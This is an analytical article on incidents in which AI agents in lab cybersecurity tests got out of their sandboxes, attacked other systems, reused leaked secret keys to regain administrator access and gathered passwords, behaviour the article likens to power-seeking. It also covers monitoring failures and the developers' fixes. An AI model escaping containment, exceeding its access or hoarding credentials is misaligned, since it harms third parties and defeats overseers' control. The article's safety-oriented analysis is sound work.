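Critics disagree about how bad that judgement was. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But he says AISI should have had monitoring designed for the experiment from the start.

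Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in the same article to grouping the incidents together. He argues that they had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". He is right about Anthropic and mostly right about AISI. But at OpenAI a monitor raised an alert in June, and people investigated it, correctly identified the cause and let the run continue, so better monitoring would not have helped there without a rule about when to stop.

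The cases also all involved models whose tasks were blocked or looked impossible. OpenAI lists impossible tasks and very persistent models as part of the "rare and unexpected confluence of events" behind its incident. Two of Anthropic's models started looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended targets, and some of AISI's agents had instructions that made their task look impossible. This combination is unlikely to stay rare, because broken tasks are common in large sets of tests and developers train models to be persistent, which customers want.

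### Reduced safeguards and the models' weights

The testers removed safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems during ExploitGym. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies made these estimates after the incidents, when they already knew what behaviour to look for, so the estimates are probably optimistic. The incidents are still poor evidence of how often public products do such things, but they are much better evidence of the risk inside laboratories, where testing without these safeguards is routine.

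None of these accounts reports that a model stole its own weights, and Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents. The models' commands had got out of the sandbox, but the models still ran on their developers' machines, so OpenAI could stop its models. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with that family of research models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

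Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access.

Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's case is less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and others gathered passwords and access that the group might find useful later. These agents were still trying to pass a test, but their behavior looked increasingly like seeking power for its own sake.

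### What the testers changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools in training or testing. OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was the reverse, and responders did not have to stop the run even though they knew the alert was real.

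OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might do worse on a new kind of attack. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. By default, these tests now run without internet access, both at Anthropic and at its partners. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the only outside connection is to the model itself and that the task is solvable.

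Anthropic also changed the wording of its instructions. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still a clear order if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The old wording would then be false, which would give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Internet access used to be standard in its cybersecurity tests, but AISI now requires a specific reason for it. Restricting access makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

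Both companies are also trying to change the models. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Anthropic tested how much bad training matters by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that the failures came partly from training, a cause that better sandboxes cannot fix.

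Forkast reports that US Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, said on August 6 that AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year. An off switch alone would have done little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not know for 11 days that it needed to.
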